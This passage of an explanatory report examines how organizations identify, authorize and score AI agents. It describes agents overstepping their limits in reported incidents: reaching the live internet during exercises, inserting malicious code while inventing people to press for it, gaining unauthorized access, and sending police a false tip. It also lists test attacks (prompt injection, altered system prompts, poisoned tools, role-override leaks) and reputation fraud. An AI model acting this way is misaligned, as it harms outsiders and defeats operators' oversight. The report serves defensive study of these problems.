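- Policy applies three rules to each database read or write.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which each attack failed. Nguyen and Husain inferred the values in parentheses from how the checks work rather than measuring them.

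| Attack | No checks | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no key asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An impostor presents a certificate that nobody can verify | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An agent presents an expired certificate | 54 | (54) | 100 | (100) | (100) |
| One organization's authority vouches for another's agent | 75 | (75) | 100 | (100) | (100) |
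| A compromised partner sends material with a hidden payload | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27 | (27) | (27) | 100 | (100) |
| Someone resubmits an approval that has already gone through | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| One organization tells another to change its records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
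| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion: one request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Someone tells an agent to ignore its role and leak data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| A staff member asks for a bulk export of records | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Average | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The average rose from 43% to 84%, or from 40% to 80% without the three attacks with filled-in values. This average depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. It rose from 43% to 100% for the first eight attacks in the table, from 15% to 73% for the next two, and from 56% to 58% for the last four. An attacker who knew how ATI works would pick one of the last four, so 84% isn't an estimate of how many real attacks ATI would stop.

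### Why some attacks failed every time and others didn't

The first eight attacks all change something that ATI compares with a record, such as a key, a date or a hash. The swapped model got through every time until ATI compared its name with the approved one. The models themselves refused to follow the altered prompt in 27% of trials, while the hash check caught it in all of them. The result of such a comparison doesn't depend on what the attacker writes or which model is running.

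In the prompt injection attack, the attacker hid an instruction in a student's advising notes for the agent to output text of the attacker's choosing. Prompt injection doesn't change the agent itself, so the agent passed all of ATI's checks. The only remaining defense was the model's own ability to resist the attack. Two of the five models never resisted it, and another resisted it 93% of the time.

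Collusion is hard to stop for a different reason. The attack combined a student's financial aid figure with the student's grades, but one of the six ordinary tasks also read private data from two offices, so a rule against the attack would have blocked that task too. ATI allows both and flags them in its log for someone to review.

The policy layer did better where a simple rule could separate good requests from bad ones. In one run, an organization told another's agent to mark a student as graduated, and the request passed the identity, trust and attestation checks. The agent saved the change when there was no policy layer, but with the layer in place the system blocked the agent's write to the database. Another rule refuses to process a transaction twice, but it relies on the transaction's number, which some models left out, so a quarter of those attacks still succeeded. The third rule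 limits bulk reads and made no measurable difference, because most models already refused the bulk export.

The checks didn't interfere with ordinary work. The agents completed 82 of 90 ordinary trials without ATI and 83 with it. But the policy layer bars organizations from writing to each other's records, and none of the six tasks seems to have required that. The supplier's agent needs to write to the manufacturer's records when it moves a delivery date. The manufacturer would have to replace the ban with a narrower rule, such as letting the agent change dates only on the supplier's own orders. Nobody has measured how well that would work.

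### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge the experiment's weaknesses. All eight organizations ran in a single process, so no request crossed a real network and no organization had its own administrators making mistakes. The models were small or old. Newer ones might refuse more of the attacks without the checks, which would raise the figures in the first column and reduce the checks' apparent benefit.

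Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, so a model could grade its own output. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, so one biased judge would rarely have changed a result, though they might all miss the same problems. In some trials with no checks or only the identity layer, model calls failed and produced empty replies, which the judges may have scored anyway. An empty reply leaks nothing, so these failures could have made the undefended system look safer than it was.

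The results are noisy, moving by 10 to 25 points even when the new layer had nothing to do with the attack. For example, the share of bulk exports that failed fell from 96% to 77% as the first three layers were added, though none of them should make an export easier. The rises for prompt injection (51% to 52%) and collusion (31% to 32%) are therefore too small to distinguish from noise. Even the improvement from 44% to 67% for the agent told to ignore its role could be chance. The policy layer's gains of 55 points or more are too large to be chance.

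These problems don't undermine the contrast between the attacks ATI fully blocked and those it barely affected, because the contrast follows from what the checks examine. A better experiment would probably change the prompt injection percentages a great deal, but not because of identity or attestation.

The same model with the same prompt can behave differently from one request to the next. *aiAuthZ* reports a test that hid an instruction to leak data in the middle of otherwise harmless logs of increasing length. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log had about 500 tokens (word fragments) but tried to obey at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. GPT-5 mini refused at every length, and two other models obeyed at every length. An attestation report for DeepSeek's agent would have been identical in all four cases, because the log is not part of the agent's configuration.

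### Known agents that exceeded their authority

Several organizations reported in 2026 that agents they were running had acted against outsiders. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents through hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took outside the exercise, on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. The project's human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

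AISI had started these agents itself and knew their models and configuration. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff then shut everything down within an hour.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In the worst, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The test instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models.

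Anthropic changed its mind in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. It now says that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to finish the task. It also regrets relying on the models' stated beliefs. This matters to anyone hoping to predict an agent's behavior from its configuration, because Anthropic built the models, tested them before release, and still did not expect anything this severe.

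Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not investigate it.

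These incidents show that an operator can know which agent it is running without knowing what the agent will do. They are weaker evidence about identity checks between companies, because none of the reports describes an agent presenting a verified credential to the system it reached. They also happened during testing and internal use, in several cases without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and AISI can't yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. The Meta agent that exposed sensitive data in March is closer to the manufacturer's situation, because it had passed every identity check.

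Surveys suggest that overstepping is also common in ordinary business use. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence, a security company. 65% said their organizations had seen agents act out of scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on their organization. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey had put the share with such violations at 53%.

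In the Cequence survey of 202 organizations, 54.5% required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while 65% saw agents act out of scope. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least 39 organizations must have been in both groups. The published figures don't show whether organizations that enforce unique identities have fewer of these incidents than others.

### Authorizing each action separately

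Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls what happened at AISI an "authority failure". The agents used abilities they already had, such as internet access, to do things nobody had asked for. Bhushan, who designs identity systems for companies, distinguishes this from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. Stronger identity checks don't prevent an authority failure.

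Bhushan wants companies to decide whether to allow each action as it happens, based on the person, the agent, the task and the record of who delegated what to whom. In the survey Mascellino describes, only 34.2% of companies checked an agent's authority when it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access.

ATI's policy layer is a small example of such a check, and the gateway in *aiAuthZ* is a fuller one. The gateway runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for it. If the purchasing agent used it, an order would go like this:

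1. Dana's software signs her message to the agent with a secret key that only she and the gateway have, and adds the time and a one-time number.
2. The gateway checks the signature and records Dana as the person the agent is now working for.
3. The model decides to place an order, and the agent sends the proposed order to the gateway.
4. The gateway checks whether Dana's role allows her to use the ordering tool. It then checks the details, such as the recipient, and how often the agent has used the tool lately.
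5. It allows or refuses the order and adds the decision to a log.

A document can still deceive the model, but it can't change the gateway's record of whom the agent is working for. Hidden text such as "the finance director has approved this" gives the agent no extra authority.

The paper tested 15 recent models on eight attacks, running each attack five times and counting a failure if the model attempted the forbidden action even once. Fourteen models completed the full set and refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The most expensive model refused half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded on any model, and each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The test's design partly guaranteed that the attacks would fail, as the paper acknowledges, because they needed tools that the policy reserved for the agent's owner. Still, the gateway blocked them regardless of how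 many the model itself refused.

A second test is more informative about identity. It used nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked the details of each action but not who had asked for it blocked four. In the other five, the attacker wanted the agent to use a tool that the agent's owner legitimately needs. A policy that doesn't check who is asking has to allow that tool for everybody or forbid it for everybody.

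A third version, with delegation tokens similar to those in Prakash's AIP but no rules about actions, blocked none of the nine. That comparison is a little unfair, because AIP's tokens are meant to work alongside a policy system, and the paper tested its own simplified versions of both rival designs. But the results suggest that identity checks and action checks are both needed, and that checking each action works much better when the system can identify who is behind it.

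### What action checks cost and miss

Strict rules also block legitimate work. In a set of simulated banking tasks, the gateway in *aiAuthZ* allowed payments only to known recipients. It stopped all seven actions that the models attempted for an attacker. It also stopped a genuine first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. None of the attacks had succeeded without the gateway, so in this test it reduced useful work without preventing any successful attack. Companies regularly pay new suppliers, and someone would have to approve each one.

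The gateway is also weaker when an attack comes through a task the user requested. If Dana asks the purchasing agent to process a supplier's PDF and the PDF contains hidden instructions, the agent is acting for Dana, so the gateway will treat its requests as hers. Only the limits on recipients, amounts and frequency can stop the attack. Even permitted actions can be harmful together, as with the forty orders of $9,900.

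The gateway also cannot govern tools that don't pass through it, so an agent with another route to the same system can act without the gateway detecting it. The paper recommends removing overlapping tools and keeping all passwords on the gateway, so that agents cannot reach the system by other routes.

The biggest difficulty is that someone has to think of the rule in advance. A gateway that let Claude Haiku 4.5 read pages but not submit forms would have stopped the false tip. But Anthropic's instructions did not cover forms, and a policy written by the same people might well have omitted them too. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and a gateway with the same broad permission would have let them through. AISI is now building finer controls on which parts of the internet its exercises can reach, and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

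The manufacturer is in a better position than AISI was, because its ordering system handles a limited number of request types. The manufacturer can write a rule for each type and enforce the rules itself, without knowing what the supplier has installed. For example, the supplier's agent might be allowed to move its own deliveries by up to a week, but need a person's approval for a longer change and a phone call to change bank details.

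### What identity still contributes

Even if identity can't stop a genuine agent from misbehaving, it helps people find out what happened and whom to contact. Anthropic says the two organizations it managed to reach about the July incidents had not noticed anything. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip either. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody knew of it until September 28, when Anthropic found it in its own test logs, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

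A signature on the request wouldn't have prevented the tip, but the police website could have used it to identify the tip as coming from Anthropic's software and notify the company the same day. This works only if the operator's network signs everything the agent sends. The agent at AISI posed as several people who didn't exist, and an agent that can choose whether to sign could do the same.

Attribution also requires good records. ATI's log records the agent and the model behind each action, and each entry contains a hash of the previous one. When Nguyen and Husain altered entries, the system detected every change, but it didn't detect the deletion of the most recent entries. In *aiAuthZ*, the gateway holds a copy of each user's key, so its operator could forge Dana's approval, and the log wouldn't be enough to settle a dispute with another company. The manufacturer should therefore keep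 its own record of what the supplier's agent asked for. In the Cequence survey, just over 46% of companies couldn't easily produce a complete record of what even one of their own agents had done over the previous 30 days.

Identity also gives the manufacturer something to revoke. In the ATI experiment, refusing all requests from a compromised partner raised the share of its attacks that failed from 37% to 93%, and most of the remaining 7% were trials in which the judges returned no verdict. But someone has to notice the problem first, and only 32.2% of the organizations in the Cequence survey could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 54.5% needed hours.

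Revoking a key doesn't repair the agent, which could come back with a new key and behave the same way. Attestation is useful here if someone has tested the models. When Anthropic recreated one kind of incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the supplier's agent caused trouble while running Mythos 5, the manufacturer could require a newer model and use attestation to check that the supplier had switched. A 30% rate would still be a good reason to keep the limits on what the agent can do.

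Finally, a known agent has an owner who can be made to handle the consequences. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The manufacturer could write similar duties into its contract with the supplier and make the supplier pay for losses from any request its agent signs. The supplier would then have a financial reason to limit the agent before the manufacturer has to.

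## Can trust scores resist manipulation?

Supporters of trust scores expect a good record to take work to build and a bad one to be hard to lose. Critics reply that anyone who can easily create new names can fake a good record and abandon a bad one. Economists and computer scientists studied both tactics long before AI agents existed, and in 2026 researchers measured how often people used them on an open registry of agents.

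### One person with many names

Inventing a track record usually takes a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities. For example, a fraudster could register a fake parts seller and 100 fake buyers, then have every buyer give the seller a glowing review.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asked whether the computers on a network could detect fake identities without a trusted authority vouching for each participant. They could test every newcomer, for example by requiring it to solve a hard puzzle within a minute. But a fraudster with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could pass as 100 participants. The tests would also have to be simultaneous, or one computer could take them under one name after another. The other option is to let accepted participants vouch for new ones. If three vouchers are enough, a fraudster with three accepted identities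 can add as many more as he likes.

Douceur concluded that, without an authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can meet, such as all participants having nearly equal resources. Many systems implicitly depend on an authority, such as the organizations that allocate web domains. If the manufacturer treats each registered domain as one operator, a fraudster who wants 100 identities has to register 100 domains, which is only a small obstacle.

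### Restarting with a clean record

Someone who uses only one name at a time can also defeat a score by dropping a name with a bad record and registering a new one. Suppose a dishonest seller's agent has two good outcomes and six bad ones. The beta rule gives it 3/10, or 0.30. Under a new name, it starts again at 0.50. To reach 0.50 under the old name, it would need four good outcomes in a row. An agent with 29 good outcomes and 69 bad ones also scores 0.30, but it would need 40 in a row to reach 0.50, so restarting helps an operator with a long bad record even more.

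The manufacturer could remove most of this advantage by starting newcomers lower. If it began every record with one imaginary good outcome and nine imaginary bad ones, a new agent would score 0.10. The agent with two good outcomes and six bad ones would score 0.17, so taking a new name would lower its score.

The stricter rule would delay honest newcomers. A new agent needs eight good outcomes in a row to reach a score of 0.90 under the ordinary rule, but 80 under the stricter one. If Northfield's agent dealt with the manufacturer once a week, it would wait about a year and a half instead of two months.

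Friedman and Resnick proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and can see the history of every name. If both players cooperate, each gains one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains two points and the victim loses one. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

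If players can't change names, they can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. A convention that does work is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, even though those players sometimes cheat them. Cheaters who take a new name have to go through this again, so they no longer gain by cheating.

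Trusting newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round would rarely spare them the dues, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable convention does noticeably better than dues when the population is large and mistakes are rare but never absent. If a share *a* of the players leaves each round, the loss is *a*/(2 − *a*) of the value of full cooperation, or about 5% when a tenth of the players leave and 11% when a fifth do. The proof covers turnover below 30%, so it doesn't apply to a market of agents that each do one job and disappear.

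An entry fee would also discourage restarts, but a fee large enough to deter a rich fraudster may keep out a poor honest newcomer. Chishti and colleagues propose that agents post a deposit and lose it for poor work. This costs honest agents less than a fee, but as Friedman and Resnick point out, someone has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit.

Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. The person stays anonymous but can't return under a second identifier of the same kind. In the model, this restores full cooperation, but it depends on the sort of trusted authority that Douceur found necessary. For companies, the nearest equivalent is a registration number, but a fraudster can get a new one by forming another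 shell company.

### Which rules can ignore false reviews

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric scoring rule can stop the fake reviewers in a Sybil attack from influencing scores. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabeling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged. An average of all reviews is symmetric because it depends on the ratings, not on who gave them.

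A fraudster could copy an entire marketplace by creating a fake counterpart for every real buyer and seller and having the fakes rate each other exactly as the real participants do. A symmetric scoring rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it gives the copy of the best seller the same score as the best seller.

The proof doesn't cover rules that start from one participant's point of view. The manufacturer could count only evidence that reaches it through companies it already deals with. The copied marketplace would then have no effect, because none of those companies is connected to it. Cheng and Friedman described a family of such rules, based on paths and flows through a network, and gave conditions under which they resist Sybil attacks.

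The drawback is that two companies may get different scores for the same agent, which makes it hard to issue a single score for everyone, as Hood's AGTP-TRUST does. An issuer can still produce one by choosing whose reports to count, but then every company that uses the score depends on that choice.

### A hundred honest orders before a fraud

A seller can also commit fraud without fake reviewers or a new name, by earning a good score on small orders and then cheating on a large one. Suppose a seller's agent fills 100 orders of $20 each, honestly and on time. Its score under the beta rule is 101/102, or 0.99. The manufacturer then prepays $40,000 for a large order, and the seller disappears. If the seller lost $2 on each small order to attract business, building the score cost $200. After the manufacturer records the fraud, the agent's score falls only to 101/103, or 0.98.

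Weighting outcomes by order value helps a good deal. If each $1,000 counts as one outcome, the 100 small orders amount to two good outcomes, and the score is only 0.75 before the fraud and falls to 0.07 after it. But a patient seller can fill larger orders first, and no rule based on past behavior can detect an intention to cheat later, so the manufacturer can only limit how much it could lose at any time.

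### Three blockchains of agent reviews

ERC-8004 records feedback about agents on public blockchains, where anyone can read it and almost anyone can post it. Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in January and February 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
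| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

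Most of the registered agents seem to be placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a description. The 3%, 4% and 15% figures are the closest the study comes to counting live agents, and even these may be too high, since a file can list a service that nobody uses.

To find false reviewers, the researchers traced the first payment each reviewer received. A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay its first transaction fee, and somebody has to send it. The researchers flagged reviewers whose first payments came from the same source, including across blockchains. They ignored payments from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because one contract may serve many unrelated people.

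A shared funding source doesn't prove fraud, since an employer might set up accounts for two honest reviewers. A careful fraudster could also escape notice by funding each account separately. But the behavior of the largest groups supports the suspicion of fraud, because their accounts moved through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 accounts wrote 96% of all feedback.

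The researchers compared scores with and without the flagged reviews for agents that had reviews from both flagged and unflagged accounts. The flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain. They made almost no difference on Base.

Hardly any reviewers showed that they had been customers. On each blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the feedback included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment agents there usually accept.

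### The price of a false reputation

The costs in the table are low because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating, up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros, and its summary function takes a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this trick but not the attack. If an agent has four ratings that average 85, two more ratings of 100 raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Popular agents' scores are harder to change, but not by much. Under this limit, lowering the most-reviewed agent's score below 90 would take about 171 ratings of zero, which would cost 46 cents at Base's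 prices.

The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, so there was little to steal, but that amount was still 259 times the median cost of an attack.

ERC-8004 warns that relying on an average of all the feedback invites Sybil attacks. Readers are meant to count only reviewers they trust or to use a scoring service that filters the reviews.

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes but haven't built or tested them. The last column of the table lists the most obvious way to get around each one.

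| Weakness | Proposed fix | What a fraudster could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders look like live agents | One standard test of whether an agent is live, with the rest hidden from searches | Set up a working service for each fake agent |
| Ratings use different scales | A list that gives each kind of rating a unit and an enforced range | Post false ratings within the range |
| One rating can move the average | A median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence | Outnumber the honest reviewers |
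| Reviewers needn't be customers | Feedback must refer to a payment or a confirmed task | Pay his own agent |
| Reviews cost almost nothing | A deposit that a false reviewer loses, or more weight for reviewers who have paid more | Win the disputes, or move larger sums between his own accounts |
| One person can use many accounts | Group reviewers by funding source, limit each group, and bar reviews from accounts the agent's owner funded | Fund the accounts through separate routes |

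These changes have to work together, because using the median alone does little to protect an agent with few ratings. A fraudster has to supply about half of an agent's ratings to control its median, but the average rated agent on Base has only about four ratings. Five false ones would outnumber them and cost just over a cent in total.

Requiring a payment seems like the most useful change because a real purchase costs money, but a fraudster who controls both the buyer and the seller keeps the money.

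### Anduin and the maximum-flow rule

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, tried to make trust scores resist manipulation by counting only payments that cost a fraudster something. Anduin rates sellers from payment records alone, without reviews. The records come from x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. Between March 23 and August 26, 2026, the researchers found 66 million such payments on 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

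Anduin starts from the sellers a buyer already uses. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent has paid a freight-quote service $10. Another company has paid the same service $6 and a weather service $4. The manufacturer has never used the weather service and wants a rating for it.

Each payment is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. The pipes connect the manufacturer to the freight-quote service ($10), that service to the other company ($6), and the other company to the weather service ($4). The rating is the maximum flow, the most that could run from the manufacturer to the weather service without exceeding any pipe's capacity. Here it is 4. If more companies used both services, there would be more routes and the flow could rise, but never above the $10 that the manufacturer has spent.

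A fraudster sets up a fake seller and a fake buyer. The fake buyer pays the fake seller $1,000, so the fraudster keeps the money and loses only a fee. The fake buyer also has to pay the freight-quote service to connect both accounts to the manufacturer, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back. If the fake buyer pays the service $2, the route has capacities of $10, $2 and $1,000, so the fake seller's rating is 2.

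The fraudster might try splitting the $2 among 100 fake buyers. Each pays two cents to the freight-quote service and $1,000 to the fake seller, with the same $1,000 reused each time. There are now 100 routes, but each can carry only two cents, so the rating is still 2. However many fake buyers there are, the total flow is limited to what they paid sellers the manufacturer already uses. Splitting the payment also raises the fees from about 3 cents to $3.40, at the 1.7 cents per payment that the researchers assume.

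### How well Anduin predicts, and what an attack costs

Ramji and colleagues tested the rule on 813 buyers who paid an established seller for the first time within 30 days of a cutoff date. Anduin used only earlier payments to rank an average of 381 possible sellers for each buyer, and the researchers checked whether the buyer's choice came first. They also calculated the cheapest way to put a fake seller first for all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total.

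Maximum flow was hard to manipulate but not very informative, because so many sellers reached the ceiling set by the buyer's own spending that 78% of buyers got ties. The researchers therefore loosened the rule in two ways. The "summed" version lets each connecting buyer use the full capacity of the manufacturer's pipes instead of sharing it. The "amplified" version pools that extra capacity, so a buyer who spent more can use more of it. In both versions, a fraudster's rating still can't exceed what the fake buyers pay real sellers.

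| Rule | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of putting a fake seller first for all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the seller's buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Add up what connected buyers spent with the seller | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Count the connected buyers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The amplified version predicted about as well as counting connected buyers, a method many shopping sites use to make recommendations, but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The attack would have cost a fifth of the 813 buyers' total spending.

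The paper's summary pairs that cost with a slightly better prediction rate of 23.6%, which comes from a variant that uses the logarithm of each amount. The guarantee about splitting doesn't hold for that variant. In the example above, dividing $2 among 100 fake buyers would raise the rating from 1.10 to 1.98. The rates in the table, like the attack costs, use dollar amounts plus fees.

The protection is also weaker against a fraudster with modest aims. Reaching the top 25 for every buyer costs $554 under the amplified rule, or about 68 cents per buyer, so an agent that tries several sellers from the top of its list is easier to fool. Ranking first for the largest buyer alone costs $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent.

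Anduin's proof assumes that the fraudster controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays and that no honest buyer has ever paid the fraudster's seller. A fraudster whose seller first fills 100 small orders honestly breaks the second assumption, so Anduin offers no protection against this kind of patient fraud.

The test measures whether a buyer chose a seller, not whether the seller did good work. A payment shows that someone bought something once, and 51% of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment. A high rating may therefore mean the seller is well known among similar buyers. New buyers get no ratings until they have paid somebody, and a new seller stays unrated until a connected buyer tries it. If several agents share one account, the rule mixes their histories.

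### Capping payments with AgentValve

Limiting the possible loss may be more practical than trying to find a score nobody can fake. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network of connections to decide whether to allow a payment.

Each connection in AgentValve has a dollar limit on how much one participant is prepared to risk on another. A buyer can pay a seller only if the connections between them have enough unused room, which the system reserves during the purchase. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the room and raises the buyer's limit for that seller by the amount of the purchase. If the buyer complains, the system permanently removes the reserved room.

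Suppose honest participants have extended a total of $20 to a fraudster's accounts. However many accounts the fraudster adds behind those connections, honest buyers never have more than $20 at risk at one time. In tests with 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Two simpler rules, which set payment limits by the number or value of good reviews, allowed 10,000 times as much. Because the researchers designed the comparison so that each new identity would add to the simpler rules' limits, it illustrates the principle more than it measures real losses.

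The cap also limits the patient fraud without making it unprofitable. After 100 honest orders of $20, the seller has earned a cap of about $2,000, so AgentValve would refuse a prepayment of $40,000. But the seller could still take $2,000 after spending $200 on preparation.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cap limits losses at any one moment, not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system releases the room and the fraudster can use it again. Malicious buyers can also destroy honest participants' room by complaining about good service, though only in proportion to what they pay honest sellers.

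AgentValve would also block many legitimate payments today. On a 1,055-account network built from six months of Ethereum transactions, it approved at most half of the sample payments. For 44% of the payments, the connections between payer and recipient were too weak for approval under any settings. Approving a simple payment costs 4 to 21 cents, too much for the one-cent purchases typical on x402.

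### Scoring known agents from a company's own logs

Open blockchain markets are close to the worst case for a trust score, because anyone can join and strangers write the reviews. In the manufacturer's ordering system, by contrast, the manufacturer decides which suppliers may connect, so it is the authority that Douceur found necessary. It also records outcomes in its own logs, where a fraudster can't post 100 false reviews for half a dollar. The ERC-8004 study gives no reason to think that 60% or 90% of such a log would be false.

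Fresh starts are also easier to prevent. The manufacturer can attach the score to the supplier as well as its agent, so that a replacement agent inherits the company's record. This is close to the fixed names in Friedman and Resnick's model, which remove the need to distrust newcomers. The manufacturer needs the same rule for its own agents. Otherwise, an employee could erase an agent's score of 300 by deleting the agent and registering it again at 500, the starting score in Microsoft's toolkit.

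A company can still get a misleading record without any outsider's help. If the procurement team both runs the purchasing agent and rates its work, it has a reason to rate generously. Chishti and colleagues recommend randomly choosing the people or programs that check the work, to make collusion harder. They also warn that an agent can learn to pass a known set of tests without becoming good at the job, and suggest generating new test tasks as the agent works.

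Sudden changes of behavior are the larger problem, because a fixed identity doesn't prevent them. Suppose the supplier's agent has 500 good outcomes and no bad ones, for a score of 0.998. An attacker then hijacks it through a hidden instruction. After ten fraudulent requests in one afternoon, its score is still 0.98, and it would take 55 in total to bring it below 0.90. A moving average in which the latest result counts for a tenth reacts much faster, falling from 1 to 0.81 after two failures, but it would fall just as fast if those failures were honest mistakes.

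Either formula works only if the manufacturer knows that the requests were bad. It might not learn of a fraudulent change of bank details until the real supplier asks weeks later why nobody has paid. Until then, the log may count each fraudulent request as a success, which would raise the agent's score.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, tested a defense against agents that build a reputation and then attack. Ten agents with known identities, three of them controlled by an attacker, answered the same question, and the system combined their answers. MiniRep weighted each agent by its record but also checked its current answer for errors and signs of manipulation. In eight such tests on programming tasks, it beat the best of seven other methods five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three percentage points on 100 tasks, too little to show that it works better against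 this attack.

The manufacturer usually judges one request rather than ten competing answers, but it can apply the same principle by checking every request regardless of the agent's score. Even an agent with a score of 0.998 should wait for the phone call when it requests payment to an unfamiliar account.

It can also borrow AgentValve's cap without using a blockchain. The ordering system could limit the total value of each agent's requests whose results nobody has yet confirmed. With a limit of $10,000, the supplier's agent could keep working normally as long as staff kept confirming its deliveries. A hijacked agent would reach the limit after $10,000 of unconfirmed orders, even if its score was still close to perfect.

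## How should unidentified agents be treated?

Most visitors to the manufacturer's website send no signature. They include people using ordinary browsers, legitimate agents whose operators haven't adopted signing, and scrapers whose operators want to stay unknown. The manufacturer still has to decide what each may do.

### What a missing signature shows

Meunier and Major, who wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, hold that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. The sender may be a person or a program, and may not be evading anything. They don't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and they write that the draft gives sites no grounds to do so. Each site can still set its own policy.

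The opposing view is that sites should limit or refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Signing is voluntary, so a site that acts only on signatures controls only the operators honest enough to sign. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) adds that sites need to tell agents from people for security, for accurate visitor statistics and for charging agents that read their pages. Operators also have little reason to sign if unsigned agents get the same access as signed ones.

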